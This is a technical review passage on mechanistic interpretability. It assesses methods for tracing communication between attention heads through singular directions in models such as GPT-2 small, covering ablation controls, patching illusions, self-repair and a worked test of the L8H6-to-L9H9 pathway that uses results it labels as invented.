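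The random control is weaker than it should be. Franco and Crovella compared each signal with the signal along an equal number of the later head's other singular directions, but did not match the two signals for strength. They also drew the control directions only from the discarded terms, which by construction add nothing to the attention score. The chosen directions are therefore almost guaranteed to have a larger effect on attention. Their effect on the final answer is better evidence, because the selection method does not guarantee it.

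An ablation's effect on the model's answer has to be measured separately from its effect on attention, as the mover head L9H6 shows. Local ablation of the signals entering L9H6 lowered its attention, as expected, but made the model favour the correct name more. Boosting the signals had the opposite effect, while global ablation made the model worse, as it did elsewhere. The connections clearly affect L9H6, but their direct effect through that head contradicts the simple account of what a mover head does.

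These traces support the part of the alignment claim about reading, since a later head's singular directions pick out signals that affect behaviour. The part about writing remains untested, because the method projects the earlier head's actual output and never uses that head's own singular directions. The relevant directions also depend on the input. When a head was not attending strongly to any one token, a completely different set of directions determined its score.

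### How many traced connections were needed

In a follow-up paper, *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) set a stricter target. They looked for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that a head would not have attended to a token if those components had not written to that subspace. The softmax makes this problem hard to solve, so they replaced the softmax with a linear measure that compares a token's score with the average score of the others. The resulting signals affected the model's performance.

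That shortcut let in many components that the attention did not depend on. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes an improved version that recalculates the true attention after each removal. It also considers each combination of component and singular direction separately, and stops once the attention falls below a threshold. The average number of connections per IOI prompt fell from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2-2B. Most of the remaining signals used one singular direction.

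Both versions find sets of signals whose removal stops the head from attending. The difference in the sets' sizes shows that this result is little evidence about any single signal in a set. If removing ten signals together stops the attention, removing only two of them may have been enough.

The smaller circuits also vary with the prompt. In GPT-2 small they depend mainly on the order of the names, and in Pythia-160m on small changes of wording. On translated prompts, the models reused many of the same components, but the signals between them were often specific to one language. A pathway that passes a test on one set of prompts may play no part in the same task on another set.

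### Learning which directions to keep

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) asked how few singular directions GPT-2 small needs for a task. They gave every direction in every attention and feed-forward matrix a mask value between 0 and 1. They then trained these values to keep the model's output close to the original while pushing as many of them as possible toward 0. When a mask removed a direction from an OV or feed-forward matrix, they replaced its signal with one from an altered prompt instead of with zero, which keeps the inputs to later layers closer to normal.

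| Task | Directions kept | Accuracy with masks / without | Exact match with the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 8.7% | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Choosing a gendered pronoun | 3.2% | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Completing a year with a later one | 4.8% | Not applicable | 0.33 |

The masks worked well on the pronoun task and fairly well on IOI, but on the year task the masked model matched the original only a third of the time. The learned masks preserved the model's output much better than keeping the strongest directions or a random selection. This result is consistent with the comparison of aligned and strong pieces in the inhibition heads.

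Ahmad and colleagues then tested the pronoun directions. On each prompt, they replaced the signal along these directions with its average for the opposite gender and multiplied the singular values. At high multipliers, such as 20, nearly every prediction switched from "he" to "she" or vice versa. This shows that the directions can control the answer, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model normally predicts pronouns, because a twentyfold increase takes the signal far outside its normal range.

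The masks don't test pathways between layers, because each matrix has its own mask and the method doesn't check whether the surviving directions match across layers. Such a check would be easy to add. If directions that survive the mask align across layers more often than equally strong directions that don't survive, alignment would be somewhat useful as a guide to function. Ahmad and colleagues note that keeping the output faithful does not establish what each direction causes.

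### Attention heads as channels

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating the whole attention head as a channel with gates. In this account, information passes from one token to another only if the two tokens activate a matching pair of QK directions and the source token also activates an OV input direction. A head can therefore have several functions, each with its own directions.

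One head in Llama 3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, has a QK piece that links holiday-related words such as "pumpkin" to seasonal words such as "Halloween". Setting that piece's singular value to zero broke the attention pattern. This confirms that the piece contributes to the pattern, but deleting an active term of the attention score almost automatically changes attention. The experiment did not measure whether the model's predictions changed.

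Cho and colleagues used a language model to write a short description of what each direction responds to. Some descriptions predicted the direction's activity perfectly on the test examples. The researchers rightly do not treat these scores as proof, because the same technique produces plausible descriptions of random features. Even when an aligned direction has a convincing label, researchers still need to test it by intervening on it.

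### A patch can create the pathway it seems to find

Even an intervention with the predicted effect can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes an "interpretability illusion" that can arise when patching a single direction instead of a whole component.

Suppose a component's activity has two coordinates, and is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. Later layers don't use the first coordinate. The second can change the model's answer, but it is 0 on both prompts, so the component doesn't help the model distinguish them.

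Patching from A into B along v = (1, 1)/√2 changes B's component along v from −1/√2 to A's value of 1/√2. This adds √2 times v, or (1, 1), to B, giving (0, 1). The second coordinate has gone from 0 to 1, a value neither prompt produces in the intact model, and the answer changes as if the component had passed on the difference between the prompts. This happens because v combines the first coordinate, which differs between the prompts but doesn't affect the answer, with the second, which affects the answer but is the same for both prompts.

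Someone inspecting the weights would not notice the problem, because the alignment between v and the coordinate that later layers read is 0.71, which would look like an excellent match in a large model.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in IOI. They trained it in a feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small that contributes almost nothing to the known circuit, yet patching it made the layer seem to carry the position of the names. Feed-forward layers are especially prone to this illusion. Each one in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden units but writes to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity have no effect on its output. Directions in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion because many later components read from it.

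Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, report that Wu and colleagues dispute whether the pathway is dormant. Makelov and colleagues also offer an equivalent description, in which the component contains two active signals that normally cancel and the patch changes only one of them. But they think it implausible that nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating components would contain such a pair for a good reason. On either description, the component as a whole does not pass on the difference, but patching one direction makes it look as if it does.

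### Does the inhibition channel survive this objection?

Merullo and colleagues answered the objection by patching their inhibition directions between minimally different IOI prompts. They measured how much the patch reduces the model's preference for the correct name over the other, where 100% means that the preference disappears on average. They also measured interchange accuracy, which is how often the model switches to the other name.

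The patch reduced the preference by 97.5% and switched the answer in 35% of cases. The corresponding figures were −8% and 0% for a baseline from the work on the illusion, and 111.5% and 45.1% for a direction that Makelov and colleagues had found using gradients. So the directions taken from the weights did nearly as well as one optimised for the task. On average, they left almost no preference between the two names, which is why the answer switched in only a minority of cases.

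These are good results, but the baseline is easy to beat. The −8% comes from patching the whole feed-forward layer, which does almost nothing in this task, yet the illusory direction inside that layer reached 46.7%. A direction can therefore beat the baseline by a wide margin without being the route the model uses.

The source of the inhibition directions provides a better defence. They lie in the outputs of heads that other experiments had already placed in the circuit, and they write to the residual stream. Removing them from the weights also weakens inhibition, which activating a dormant route through patching would not explain. The reply does not include a test that patches the same heads' whole outputs on the same prompts.

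Tanyel and Ayvaz explain why that comparison matters by proving that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of a signal add up to the effect of the whole. So if one part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest of the signal must have an opposite effect. In the two-coordinate example, patching v raises the second coordinate by 1, patching the perpendicular direction lowers it by 1, and patching both leaves it unchanged.

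Patching a direction that was trained to change the answer often has a larger effect than patching the whole state. On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, a widely used training method typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to target the effect the network itself produces, and most of the excess disappeared.

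Singular directions have an advantage here because they are computed from the weights and are not trained to have a large effect. Testing all 64 pieces of a head and reporting only the most effective one loses part of that advantage. Choosing the piece on some prompts and measuring its effect on others would restore it.

### Backups and alternative circuits

Interventions can also miss real pathways. When researchers remove a component, later ones sometimes compensate, an effect called self-repair. The IOI circuit has backup mover heads that do little until the main mover heads are removed. Makelov and colleagues cite earlier work in which such backups made important components look unimportant under patching. Self-repair may explain why removing L7H3's piece did so little and why removing L4H11 hardly affected copying in Wang's test.

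Redundant paths cause the same difficulty without any active repair. Franco and Crovella removed the traced signals of two first-layer heads, L0H9 and L0H11. Removing both sets from the heads' outputs did more damage than removing either one. The effect was smaller when they removed the signals only at the inputs of the later heads, which suggests that the model had other routes for the same information. Tracing on a single run removes nothing, so it avoids self-repair but can't show that a signal is necessary.

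Redundancy also means that a successful intervention may not identify a single mechanism. Suppose three heads each send the same signal and any two are enough for the correct answer. Removing any one head then still leaves the correct answer, and three two-head circuits each reproduce the behaviour. A researcher who found one of these circuits could report that it was sufficient, but would be wrong to call it the model's mechanism.

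In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam et al. (2025) learned a gate for every attention head in models from the Llama 3 family and classified the heads by whether they helped a task, interfered with it or made no difference. The models contained several small sets of heads that were each sufficient for the same task, and the role of one head often depended on which others were active. Whether a pathway is necessary or sufficient therefore depends on the state of the rest of the network during the test.

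A flexible enough search can even create the mechanism it is meant to find. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a 2025 analysis by Sutter and colleagues, who observed that a learned linear map between a network and a proposed explanation sometimes scores higher than the network's own accuracy. They suggest that the map may have learned the task. This is less likely with fixed singular directions than with learned ones, though a researcher can still try different layers, pieces and multipliers until something works.

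### Testing one proposed pathway

The link from L8H6 to L9H9 is a good case for a worked test. In the proposed pathway, the third-strongest piece of L8H6 carries information about which name to avoid into L9H9's queries at the last token. The researcher fixes the piece, the prompts and the prediction before running the test. Replacing the signal with its value from a prompt with the names in the opposite order should shift both L9H9's attention and the model's answer towards the other name.

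**Patch only this connection.** Let o be the output of L8H6 at the last token and u the piece's output direction. The signal is s = u·o. If its value on the other prompt is s′, the researcher gives L9H9's query the vector

x + (s′ − s)u

in place of the stream vector x. Everything else in the model still receives x, including L9H9's keys and values and the feed-forward layer between the two heads. The normalisation divisor also stays at its original value. Any change in the answer must then come through L9H9's query.

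**A fair control uses a direction of equal strength.** If s is 8 and s′ is −6, the patch has length 14. Adding a random vector of length 14 is too weak a control, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given direction that L9H9 reads and so hardly affects the head. The aligned direction would have a larger effect even if it carried nothing useful.

The control should match the real patch in strength after L9H9 has read it. A change δ in the query's stream vector changes the attention score for a token y by δᵀW_QK y. The researcher should therefore take random directions from the subspace that L9H9's query reads and scale each one until W_QKᵀδ is as long as it is for the real patch. If the proposed direction moves attention between the two names more than, say, 99% of these controls do, its effect is specific to the names and not just a result of strong coupling to L9H9.

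To test necessity, the researcher replaces s with its average over many prompts, both with and without the backups. The table gives invented results for L9H9's inhibition score.

| What the researcher removes from L9H9's query | Inhibition score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 |
| The proposed signal | 0.60 |
| A random signal of matched strength | 0.68 |
| The whole output of L8H6 | 0.57 |
| The outputs of the other three inhibition heads | 0.40 |
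| Those three outputs and the proposed signal | 0.15 |
| The outputs of all four heads | 0.10 |

The proposed signal contributes 0.10 to the score when the other heads are present and 0.25 when they aren't. The 0.25 figure better reflects what the pathway can do, but it overstates how much the intact model depends on it. The signal also accounts for less of the score than the whole output of L8H6, as expected. If removing the signal lowered the score more than removing the whole output, the researcher would need to find out what the rest of the output was cancelling.

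**Restoring the signal tests sufficiency.** Starting from the last row of the table, the researcher puts back only the proposed signal. If the score rises from 0.10 to 0.35, the pathway can carry a good part of the inhibition without the other three heads, but not all of it. Restoring matched random signals should raise the score much less. The researcher should also run the same tests on the model's preference between the two names, because attention and the answer can move in opposite directions, as with L9H6.

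The prompts should include new names and sentence forms, the Laundry List task, and lists in ordinary text, where Merullo and colleagues found the inhibition heads active. They should also include sentences with no repeated item, for which the proposal predicts little effect. Results for the two name orders need separate averages because scaling the piece in L8H10 raised inhibition for one order and lowered it for the other. A single average could be close to zero even for a direction with a large effect.

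**The same test is also needed on pairs that nobody proposed.** One success shows that this pathway works, but not that alignment is a good way to find pathways. To test that, the researcher needs a random sample of equally well-aligned pairs, which might include L8H3, and another of pairs with ordinary alignment. If 6 of 40 aligned pairs pass and 2 of 40 ordinary pairs do, alignment triples the chance of finding a functional connection on these tasks, but 34 of the 40 aligned pairs still fail the test.
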